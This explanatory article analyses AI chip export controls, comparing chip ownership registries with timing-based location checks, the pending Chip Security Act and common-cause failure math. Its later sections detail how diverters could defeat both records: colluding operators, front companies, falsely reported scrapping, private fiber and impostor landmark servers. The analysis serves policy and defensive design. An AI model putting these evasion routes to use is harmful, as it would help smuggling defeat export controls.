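# When AI chip ownership records and location checks fail together

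## What an ownership record and a location check each claim

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, decides who may have them. BIS has few means of tracking a chip once it has left the country, and some chips end up in places or hands that the export license does not allow. This is called diversion, whether smugglers carry the chip across a border or unauthorized people use it where it is.

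Researchers and lawmakers have proposed two kinds of evidence for tracking AI chips. An ownership record, kept by a company or a government, lists a chip's holder and the place where the chip should be. A location check is a remote test in which the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a computer at a known place times the reply to work out how far away the chip can be.

Suppose an official at BIS has an ownership record and a location check for the same shipment. A central registry lists a Malaysian firm as the holder of 1,000 chips in a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and a location check from last week puts the chips in Malaysia. The firm now wants a license for 2,000 more, and the official must decide whether to believe the file. The location check does not prove that the ownership record is correct, even though the two agree and the check rests on physics rather than paperwork.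 They cover different things, and each covers less than it appears to.

### How an ownership record comes about

An ownership record builds up over the life of a chip, and a different party supplies each part of it.

| Stage | Who supplies the entry | Who confirms it | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip designer: serial number and built-in key | Nobody outside the company | Yes, as a company record |
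| First sale and export | The exporter or its freight forwarder: invoice, export filing, license papers | BIS may review the papers | Yes |
| Resale | Distributors and resellers: invoices in their own books | Nobody as a routine | Yes, but scattered |
| Transfer report | The seller or the new holder | Whoever keeps the registry | Proposed |
| Installation | The data center: receiving report, inventory log | An inspector, if one visits | In part |
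| Scrapping | The data center | Nobody as a routine | Proposed, as a transfer report |

The paper trail is most detailed at the border. Before the goods leave, the exporter must file the shipment's details electronically with the government. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents an auditor could then compare: the license, the export filing, the invoice, the purchase order, the customer's signed statement of who will use the chips and for what, the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the receiving warehouse's report. If the parties, quantities and destinations match throughout, the shipment probably moved as declared. BIS has the authority to make this comparison, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so.

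After that, ownership is harder to trace. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but they sell to many small resellers scattered around the world. The buyer and seller in each resale keep the invoice, but nobody collects the invoices in one place. US rules hold Nvidia and the server builders responsible for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller planned it, although a seller who notices warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately ignore them. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but proving a violation may require company records, and perhaps inspections, in another country. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking every chip through these resales is not feasible. They rate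 document checks "low" for effectiveness because sellers can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

BIS's license and export records add up past shipments out of the country. They do not show what a particular building holds today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. The exception is data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its "validated end user" program, which must keep such logs and report twice a year. Even those logs are kept by the operator, the company that runs the data center, its network and its staff.

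A true entry can also become false within a month. In *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald told the AI publication Transformer that in the usual smuggling route, a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Every document up to the import could be genuine.

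Chips also leave a firm's stock because they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, the Malaysian firm would remove four or five of its 1,000 chips every year. Unless somebody reports each removal, the ownership record will list chips the firm no longer has, even if no one has done anything wrong, and the firm could plausibly say that a missing chip failed and was thrown out.

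The proposed remedy is a chip registry, a central database with one ownership record per chip, filed under its serial number or cryptographic identity. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, suggests recording an identifier for each chip, the company that bought it, the site or country of deployment, and other relevant details. The report credits the idea of a registry to 2023 papers by Shavit and by Baker. To stay current after the first sale, the registry would need transfer reports, which tell the record-keeper when a chip has changed hands, moved or been scrapped.

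Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run the registry and extend it to re-exports from third countries, though they concede that this would require cooperation from re-exporters and foreign governments that may not be available everywhere. They expect the registry to expose inconsistencies between different companies' reports, which seems right, but it would not catch false reports that agree with each other.

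As of December 2026, there is no central registry and no general duty to report transfers. A real official with the Malaysian file would have a license application, an export filing and whatever invoices the exporter chose or was required to hand over.

### How a location check works

The location check begins in the factory. Each advanced AI chip carries a secret key of its own, and the chipmaker keeps what it needs to recognize that key's signature. With the key the chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement that proves which device it is and what software it runs. An attestation alone has no geography in it, since a signature made in Shenzhen looks the same as one made in Kuala Lumpur. Location attestation adds a clock:

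1. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. This is a fresh random number, so nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends the signed reply back.
3. The server notes the round-trip time, the interval between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
4. An attestation service, usually the chipmaker's own, checks the signature and reports whether it is valid and which chip made it.
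5. The verifier converts the time into a distance.

The conversion rests on the fact that no signal outruns light. In optical fiber light travels at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and come back, so

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km.

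The round-trip time gives an upper limit on the chip's distance. Indirect cable routes, queues at routers and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the round trip, which widens the circle where the chip could be even though the chip is no farther away. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because a chip in the next room can also reply slowly over a congested network.

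A 1,000 km radius around a server in Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and much of Sumatra but leaves out part of Malaysian Borneo, so this one measurement can't show that the chips are in Malaysia. It does rule out China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a 10-millisecond round trip allows a distance of only 1,500 km. For this reason, IAPS treats showing that a chip is *not* in a restricted country as easier than finding a chip anywhere on earth, which still has unsolved problems. It thinks a check for the easier task is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Replies to several landmark servers narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap, and IAPS puts the precision of such methods between about 10 km and 1,000 km.

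That is much less precise than GPS, which is accurate to within 100 meters. But a device calculates its own GPS position and reports it, and IAPS notes that equipment for faking the satellite signal costs around $200. Timing is harder to fake because nobody can make a reply from a distant device arrive sooner than physics allows.

The size of the circle depends on the signal speed that designers assume. If they use the speed of light in fiber, the circle is a hard limit for any signal that travels by ordinary fiber, but it is often too large to be useful. Using the slower speeds typical of everyday internet traffic shrinks the circle to a useful size, but makes it only an estimate. IAPS points out that a private fiber line, free of congestion and detours, can carry replies faster than the estimate assumes, which makes a chip look closer than it is. An official who receives a location result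 should therefore ask which speed the verifier used. A result of "within 1,000 km at the speed of light in fiber" is less precise than "within 400 km on typical network conditions", but it is safer to rely on.

Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a version that times replies to its own servers. They rate the method's effectiveness "high" but call the method "novel", meaning no export authority relies on it yet. In their design, the chipmaker would also set up the landmark servers, and the exporter or end user would start the exchange when BIS asks.

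Published cost estimates are low, but they disagree. IAPS's summary of its report says a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same report for under $1 million in firmware development plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The smaller figure may describe a narrower scheme, so the larger one is safer for planning a network that covers many countries. A large chipmaker could afford either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were cheaper than inspections and company declarations, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

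### What each record leaves out

An ownership record consists of a name, a number and an address written down by somebody with an interest in the transaction. The entry would be the same whether the chips were in their racks, in a warehouse in another country or in pieces. It also doesn't establish who is behind the registered name, which matters when the holder is a front company, which buys or holds chips for someone who isn't allowed to have them.

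A location check shows that a working key responded from within a certain distance at a certain moment. It reaches only chips that have power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald stress that it gives little visibility during shipping and storage, when much smuggling happens. If 940 of the Malaysian firm's 1,000 chips respond, the check provides evidence about only those 940. The other 60 may be broken, switched off, still in boxes or in Shenzhen, and the check can't distinguish between these cases. A verifier needs the ownership record to know that 1,000 chips should have responded. The two kinds of evidence complement each other here, and IAPS argues that a registry would make it substantially harder to fake locations on a large scale.

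The check also doesn't show who owns the chip, who rents it or what they run on it, because none of these affect the travel time of a signal. If a Chinese company rents computing power over the internet from a data center in Kuala Lumpur, the location results stay the same. US policy already treats this kind of remote access as a separate problem. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule as a first step toward blocking Chinese firms' access to large clusters of chips abroad, as the reporter Maggie Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

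If both of the official's records are sound, they show that someone registered 1,000 chips to a Malaysian firm, and that the ones that responded to last week's location check were too close to Kuala Lumpur to be in China. They don't show who was using the chips.

### The law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, US law did not yet require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would oblige the Commerce Department to require some form of tracking. Its House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, set out a full text on June 28 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.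 The requirement applies to data center chips, except those inside the United States. The text does not direct Commerce to require a remote off-switch or hardware changes.

The 2025 bill, in the copy from the House Select Committee on China, defined such a mechanism only in general terms, as a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The June text names four kinds that would count:

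- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another entity that Commerce judges reliable;
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, which is the timing method described above;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that no illegal diversion has taken place.

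The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" rest on the firm's word and involve no cryptographic signature from a chip. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A shipment could therefore comply with the Act even if none of its chips ever responded to a landmark server, and an official who reads "compliant" in a file would still have to find out which method was used.

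The Act would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip. Commerce could also compel anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. This is the closest the legislation comes to a chip registry. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the record should be mandatory, and objects that "periodic" inspections give a site time to move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which differs from the June version on reporting. In March, Commerce's final rule had to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it is allowed to be. In June, the rule "may include" one. A chip that stops responding is one of the few warnings a location check can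 give, and the June wording lets Commerce decide whether anyone must report it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on March 26 that it had advanced the bill, in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. The same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays both statements from MIT Technology Review. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment, so the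 claim rests on his word. The H100 prototype is better evidence that the basic measurement works, although it does not show that the method would work across millions of chips whose owners have reasons to cheat.

Supporters have since tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. Huizenga had drafted a similar amendment to the previous year's bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. The House passed its version of the new bill 219 to 206 on July 22, 2026, while the Senate's was stuck, MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November 11, the Senate version contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills, and the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers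 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put all three bills into the final defense package. Eastland, citing anonymous sources, reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed and that the bills had changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the text, which could differ from the June version, and both chambers still had to vote. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 and keeps the June version's timetable, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require a mechanism.

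Nvidia acted first, announcing on November 30 that it would require overseas "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialize in AI computing, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Its chief executive testified to Scott's committee about export compliance three days later. Fleet Intelligence verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, for use in Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. The company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers, while Eastland says it covers neocloud customers outside the United States in general. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will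 enforce the requirement or what penalty customers would face for ignoring it.

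## Finding what the two records both depend on, and what that does to the odds

When two records agree, the agreement counts for something only if a failure behind one of them would have left the other intact. The official with the Malaysian file therefore needs to know what the two records have in common. Two lists are enough to find out:

1. List every party, key, database and assumption that must hold for the ownership record to be right.
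2. Make the same list for the location check.
3. Next to each item, write down who controls it.
4. Mark everything that is on both lists, and any two items that the same party controls.

In the design that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the chipmaker supplies both the landmark servers for the location check and the factory serial numbers for the ownership record. It is easy to overlook this shared control because the location check doesn't use the serial numbers and the ownership record doesn't use the servers.

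For the 1,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur, the two lists give this table:

| What must hold | Its part in the ownership record | Its part in the location check | On both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is honest | Files the receiving report, inventory log and transfer reports | Controls the chips' power and network, and starts the exchange | **Yes** |
| The buyer's legal identity is what it seems | Supplies the name in the entry | Lets the official read "chips in Malaysia" as "chips held by a permitted firm" | **Yes** |
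| The chipmaker is honest and secure | Supplies the serial numbers and the record of the first sale | Supplies the keys, firmware, landmark servers and attestation service | **Yes** |
| The registry is accurate | Holds the entry | Supplies the list of chips that should answer, and from where | **Yes** |
| The exporter's papers are genuine | Support the license and the first entry | None | No |
| The resellers' invoices are genuine | Support later changes of holder | None | No |
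| The assumed signal speed is right | None | Turns a time into a distance | No |

Each marked row is a common point of failure, meaning one party, key, database or assumption whose failure makes both records wrong at once. In the unmarked rows, one record can expose an error in the other. If a reseller forges an invoice, for example, the location check can still catch it, because chips in Shenzhen can't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds. But many unmarked rows are little reassurance, because a smuggler needs only one marked row to defeat both records.

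The buyer's identity is the least obvious entry because the timing measurement doesn't use the firm's name, but the official does use it when concluding from a signal that the right company has the chips. The four marked rows may also involve fewer than four parties. If the Malaysian firm runs its own data center, the buyer and the operator are the same company.

A registry that ties each chip to a site makes locations harder to fake, but it also makes the location check depend on the registry, which adds a shared dependency to the table. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner.

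Nuclear safety analysts do something similar for pumps and valves. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components in its plant models that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For chips, the manufacturer is the chipmaker, and the operator is responsible for maintenance and environment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 20 ways of checking how states use AI chips into six "largely independent" layers, and the methods within a layer share their assumptions. All the methods that rely on security features inside the chip are in one layer. By that logic, a second landmark server makes the location check more precise without giving the official a second source.

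### Three kinds of joint failure

Sometimes one party falsifies both records. An operator that has sent chips to Shenzhen can report them as installed and, because it also runs the network, interfere with the location check. The false records match because the same people prepared them.

In other cases both records are true but don't show who is using the chips. A front company might hold 1,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur, as recorded, while people the license excludes use them. Looking for tampering won't help the official, because there was none, and a more precise location check would only confirm that the chips are near Kuala Lumpur.

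The two records can also agree automatically because one is derived from the other. Suppose the Malaysian firm falsely reports 60 chips as scrapped and ships them to China. The registry now lists 940. The verifier takes its list of chips from the registry, tests those 940 and gets a response from every one. The records match perfectly, as they would have however many chips the firm had written off. They are also bound to agree on location if the registry fills in each chip's address from its latest location result. To catch this, the official has to ask where each field came from and whether the two records could have disagreed. If they couldn't, they count as one record.

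### The chance that both miss

A record misses a diversion when the chips or their use have gone somewhere the license forbids and the record shows no sign of it. Let *a* be the chance that the ownership record misses a given diversion and *b* the chance that the location check does. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other, the chance that both miss is *ab*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, that is 0.02, or 2%. Nobody has measured how often either record misses, so these inputs are illustrative, as are all the probabilities and sums of money in the calculations below.

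Now add a shared cause, such as a colluding operator, that is present in a fraction *s* of diversions and defeats both records whenever it is present. In the remaining 1 − *s*, the two records miss independently, as before. So

joint miss = *s* + (1 − *s*)*ab*.

With *s* = 0.05 this gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, more than three times the figure for independent misses.

At best, an analyst would know how often each record misses a diversion overall, not the separate values of *a*, *b* and *s*. The overall miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24 for the ownership record and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 for the location check. Multiplying the two gives 0.035, half the true figure. The analyst can't detect this error from the two rates alone, only by looking at cases where one record has already missed. In this example, once the ownership record has missed a diversion, the location check misses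 it 29% of the time (0.069 / 0.24), twice its usual rate.

Suppose the chipmaker then improves the location check enough to cut *b* from 0.1 to 0.01. The probability of a joint miss falls by only a quarter, to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.052. Improving the check further can't bring it below 0.05, because the shared cause alone contributes that much. Past a certain point, the money is better spent on reducing *s*.

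The official, though, wants to know how likely a diversion is when both records are clean, which also depends on how common diversion was to begin with. If 100 of 1,000 files like the Malaysian one involve a diversion, and honest sites always produce two clean records, then the honest sites supply 900 clean files. The diversions add 6.9 on average, because both records are clean for 6.9% of them. So about 0.8% of the clean files (6.9 of 906.9) involve a diversion.

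This evidence lowers the official's estimate from 10% to under 1%. Multiplying the observed miss rates would have given 0.4%, which is somewhat too low. The assumption about honest sites matters little, because the estimate would rise only to 0.9% if broken chips and late paperwork spoiled the records of a fifth of those sites.

The starting figure of 10% matters more. If 30% of the files involved a hidden diversion, a file with two clean records would still have a 2.9% chance of being one of them. The true rate is very uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions.

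### What engineers know about common causes

Engineers have dealt with the same problem in backup systems for decades. In nuclear safety and elsewhere they often use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes that take out its twin as well. If each of two identical pumps fails with probability *Q*, the chance that both fail is roughly

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

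With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Two independent pumps would fail together with probability 0.0001, so a shared cause behind one failure in ten makes joint failure about eleven times more likely. The term β*Q* corresponds to *s* in the formula for the two records. The records miss at different rates, so they have no single β. The shared cause accounts for 21% of the ownership record's misses and 34% of the location check's.

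Two systems can share causes of failure even when people have taken care to keep them apart. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which separate people write N programs from one specification, and a computer runs them side by side and accepts the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

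Knight and Leveson gave 27 students the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and they were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

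Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 127 if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed.

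Multiplying two programs' failure rates can badly underestimate how often both fail together. In the million cases, a program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. The Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program did. If they had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same case.

The most likely explanation is that the students found the same parts of the problem hard. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

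The smuggler's skill could also be a common cause, even though it isn't a party or a key that somebody could list. Suppose half of the smugglers are skilled and get past the ownership record with probability 0.35 and the location check with probability 0.19, while the others do so with probabilities 0.05 and 0.01. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1. But the probability that both miss a smuggler is (0.35 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.01) / 2 = 0.034 instead of 0.02, even with no colluding operator and no stolen key. The term *ab*, the product of the two averages, is therefore probably too low as well.

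Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and said that their result might not extend to others. They also said that N-version programming could still reach a required reliability with more versions. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of making inaccurate statements about it. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Strigini (2007) concludes in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* that all the empirical evidence shows some protection from using different programs. Similarly, in the formula for the two records, adding the location check cuts missed diversions from 24% to 6.9%, which is a large gain but well short of what multiplying the two miss rates would predict.

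Knight and Leveson also criticized two earlier experiments that treated programs as correct whenever their outputs agreed, because that method could not detect an error the programs shared. An official who approves a license because two records match makes the same mistake, and would miss any error common to both records.

### Why smugglers are worse than chance

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that some basic lessons of reliability engineering carry over to security. One large difference is that a smuggler, unlike a mechanical fault, deliberately looks for whatever will defeat both records.

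Baker and colleagues assume that a rational violator attacks whichever part of a verification scheme is least likely to catch it, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. They are describing separate routes to a violation, such as hiding a data center or lying about the use of a known one. When two records cover the same shipment, however, a smuggler has to get past both, and the safest way to do that is to exploit something both records depend on.

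This changes *s*. In the example, five of the 100 diversions involved the shared cause and 95 did not. Suppose other smugglers learn of the shared weakness and 45 of the 95 switch to it, raising *s* to 0.5. All 50 diversions that use it get through, as does one of the other 50, on average, so 51 of the 951 clean files now involve a diversion. When both records are clean, the chance of diversion is now 5.4% instead of 0.8%, though the file looks the same to the official. With the ownership record alone, the chance would be 6.3%, so the location check adds almost nothing, even though its physics still works.

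Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same case, even if they gave different wrong answers. A user who compared those differing answers could tell that something was wrong. A smuggler who controls both records will also make them match, so comparing them won't reveal the deception.

Past cases are also a poor guide to *s*. When neither record shows a diversion, the site looks honest and the case may never reach the enforcement files, so an analyst who works from those files will find few shared causes. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had the gold program to compare with. BIS would have to inspect a random sample of sites whose records agree. For BIS to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.8% of such sites hide a diversion, about 370 inspections would have to find none, assuming the inspectors were never fooled. In *The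 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can justify the assumption of independence for life-critical software, which has to be far more reliable than this. BIS needs less evidence, but smugglers could change their methods before it finished the 370 inspections.

### When an imperfect check still deters

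Supporters of location checks reply, with good reason, that a check doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as evading it takes money or effort. AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure location check would give BIS early warning of suspicious activity, help it direct its few investigators and raise a smuggler's risk of getting caught. Avellar and Grunewald add that the costs of evasion "compound" when an agency uses several methods together.

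The formula shows where the benefit comes from. Adding the location check to the ownership record reduces the share of missed diversions by

(1 − *s*) × *a* × (1 − *b*).

With *s* = 0.05 the reduction is 0.171, or about 17 diversions in every 100. With *s* = 0.5 it is 0.09. If every smuggler used the shared weakness it would be zero, because the benefit comes only from smugglers who do not use it.

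Suppose a smuggler makes $10 million if a consignment gets through and loses $2 million if BIS catches it. With only the ownership record in place, he succeeds one time in five and gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = $0.4 million. With both records in place, he succeeds one time in 50 and loses an average of 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 10 = $1.76 million. Adding the location check makes smuggling unprofitable for him, even though the check can still fail.

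Whether the supporters are right depends on what he does next. He can quit, or he can pay to use the shared weakness and collect the full $10 million, which is profitable unless arranging it costs more than that. Baker and colleagues allow for this cost in their weakest-link argument, noting that a violator may accept a higher risk of detection if the safer route is expensive.

Suppose the 95 smugglers who had not been using the shared weakness must each either switch to it or quit. Everyone who switches gets through, as do the five who were already using it. The ownership record alone missed 24 diversions in 100, so if all 95 quit, adding the location check cuts undetected diversions from 24 to five. If 19 switch, the total is back to 24. The location check therefore reduces undetected diversion only if no more than 18 switch and at least 77 quit.

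Checking both records makes evasion harder when each has to be evaded separately, as when a smuggler must forge invoices and also fake a chip's location. But a smuggler who has already set up a front company in Malaysia to buy the chips, and who can use them there over the internet, doesn't have to do anything more when BIS adds a location check.

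## Judging the site: when the operator runs the network and files the reports

Suppose the Malaysian firm runs its own data center and has secretly sent some of its 1,000 chips to Shenzhen. As the operator, it has a hand in both records:

| What the operator controls | What it can falsify | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Which machines stand in the racks on inspection day, and what their labels read | The keys inside chips that have left |
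| The host computers | Anything that ordinary software reports about the chips, such as their number, model or position | A signature from a key that exists only in the chip |
| The network path | Which chips are reachable, how slowly they reply, and which outside servers they seem to be talking to | A reply that arrives sooner than light allows |
| The staff who meet inspectors | What the inspectors see and hear | What the inspectors test for themselves |
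| The filings | Receiving reports, inventory logs and transfer reports | The copies that the exporter and the carrier keep |

After delivery, nearly every new entry in the ownership record depends on what the operator reports. The location check also runs through the operator's machines and cables, but the operator can't make a distant chip's reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. If the check uses that limit properly, the official can learn something the operator would rather hide.

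### What a fast reply rules out

The landmark server nearest to the Malaysian site might be in Singapore, about 315 km from Kuala Lumpur. A message from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur and back takes at least 3 milliseconds in optical fiber. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip covers 5,200 km and takes at least 26 milliseconds in fiber. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for any signal, it would take 17 milliseconds.

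An authenticated reply is one that carries a valid signature from the chip's own key. What it proves depends on how soon it arrives:

| Round-trip time from Singapore | Greatest distance in fiber | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Does it exclude Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went by fiber |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

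A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds could be in Kuala Lumpur, Singapore or part of Sumatra, but not anywhere in China. One that replies in 40 milliseconds could also be in Shenzhen or Shanghai.

The operator can add delay but cannot remove it. It could hold back replies from its Malaysian chips until they took as long as replies from Shenzhen, then blame a congested line for both. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore treats timing as one-sided evidence. A verifier can allow for this by accepting only fast replies. If the limit in Singapore is 17 milliseconds, adding delay can only make the operator's own chips fail.

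A strict pass mark is practical only where a landmark is close. Alpay and Alpay tested this on rented machines, using public measurement servers as landmarks. For one machine, which the provider said was in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That circle ruled out nine of 11 false locations, including Singapore and New York, but left two, one of them as far away as Reykjavik.

A measurement server got a reply from a second machine, which had Nvidia's B200 chip, in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 km away. Combining measurements from 168 servers put the machine within 44 km of its advertised site and ruled out all 11 false locations. None of these tests included an operator trying to mislead the servers.

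### Speeds measured on ordinary routes

The distances so far assume the fastest possible signal. *CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, cites an estimate that ordinary internet traffic travels at four ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133,000 km per second. At that speed, a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 39 milliseconds.

A verifier who relies on this figure will take any reply under 39 milliseconds as proof that a chip is not in Shenzhen. But IAPS's warning about private fiber applies here, since an operator with a direct line could get a genuine reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in little more than 26 milliseconds. The verifier would read a 30-millisecond reply as placing the chip within 2,000 km, when it could be 3,000 km away. Cables never run perfectly straight, so the real gap is somewhat smaller, but the verifier can't tell by how much without knowing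 the operator's route.

CPV uses three verifying servers that form a triangle around the place where a device claims to be. It then draws a triangle between the device and each pair of servers, using the delays themselves as side lengths instead of converting them into absolute distances. The areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the servers' triangle if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside. Added delay generally lengthens the sides and makes the sum too big, which makes a dishonest device more likely to fail the check.

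Abdou and colleagues tested CPV on PlanetLab, a research network, with machines in the United States and Canada. It rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) when the device was more than 200 km from its claimed location. They assumed an opponent with a laptop or phone who hides behind a proxy or a virtual private network. A data center operator is a stronger opponent because it may be able to buy faster routes, which shorten the sides of the triangles instead of lengthening them. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how often CPV would catch such an operator.

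### Who does the timing

A 5-millisecond reply excludes Shenzhen only on three conditions:

- The verifier does the timing, on a clock that the operator can't touch.
- The landmark is genuine and stands where the verifier thinks it does.
- The key exists only in the chip that the verifier is asking about.

The second condition depends mainly on whoever runs the landmark servers, usually the chipmaker, but it can fail without any dishonesty. In Alpay and Alpay's B200 test, one of the 169 servers that originally replied reported a physically impossible time. They attributed this to an error in the server's registered position and discarded the server because it contradicted the rest.

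Whether the first condition holds depends on the design. IAPS describes a basic version in which the chip sends a message containing the current time to several servers. It notes that either side could start the exchange, an implementation detail that could affect security. If the operator is colluding, it matters most whose clock produces the result.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports an objection from Scott Best, a senior director of silicon security at the chip company Rambus. Suppose a system calculates its location by timing replies from three Google servers. In a private data center, the owner can run machines that pose as those servers, and the chip will wrongly calculate that it is only 5 milliseconds from Google. The speed of light doesn't prevent this because the signal never leaves the building.

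Best considers the problem solvable. In his design, the servers prove their identity cryptographically, and a security processor takes the measurements as part of system startup. This would stop an operator from using impostor servers, but the clock would still be in the operator's building, so the result would depend on the chip's clock and firmware resisting tampering by someone with physical access to the chip.

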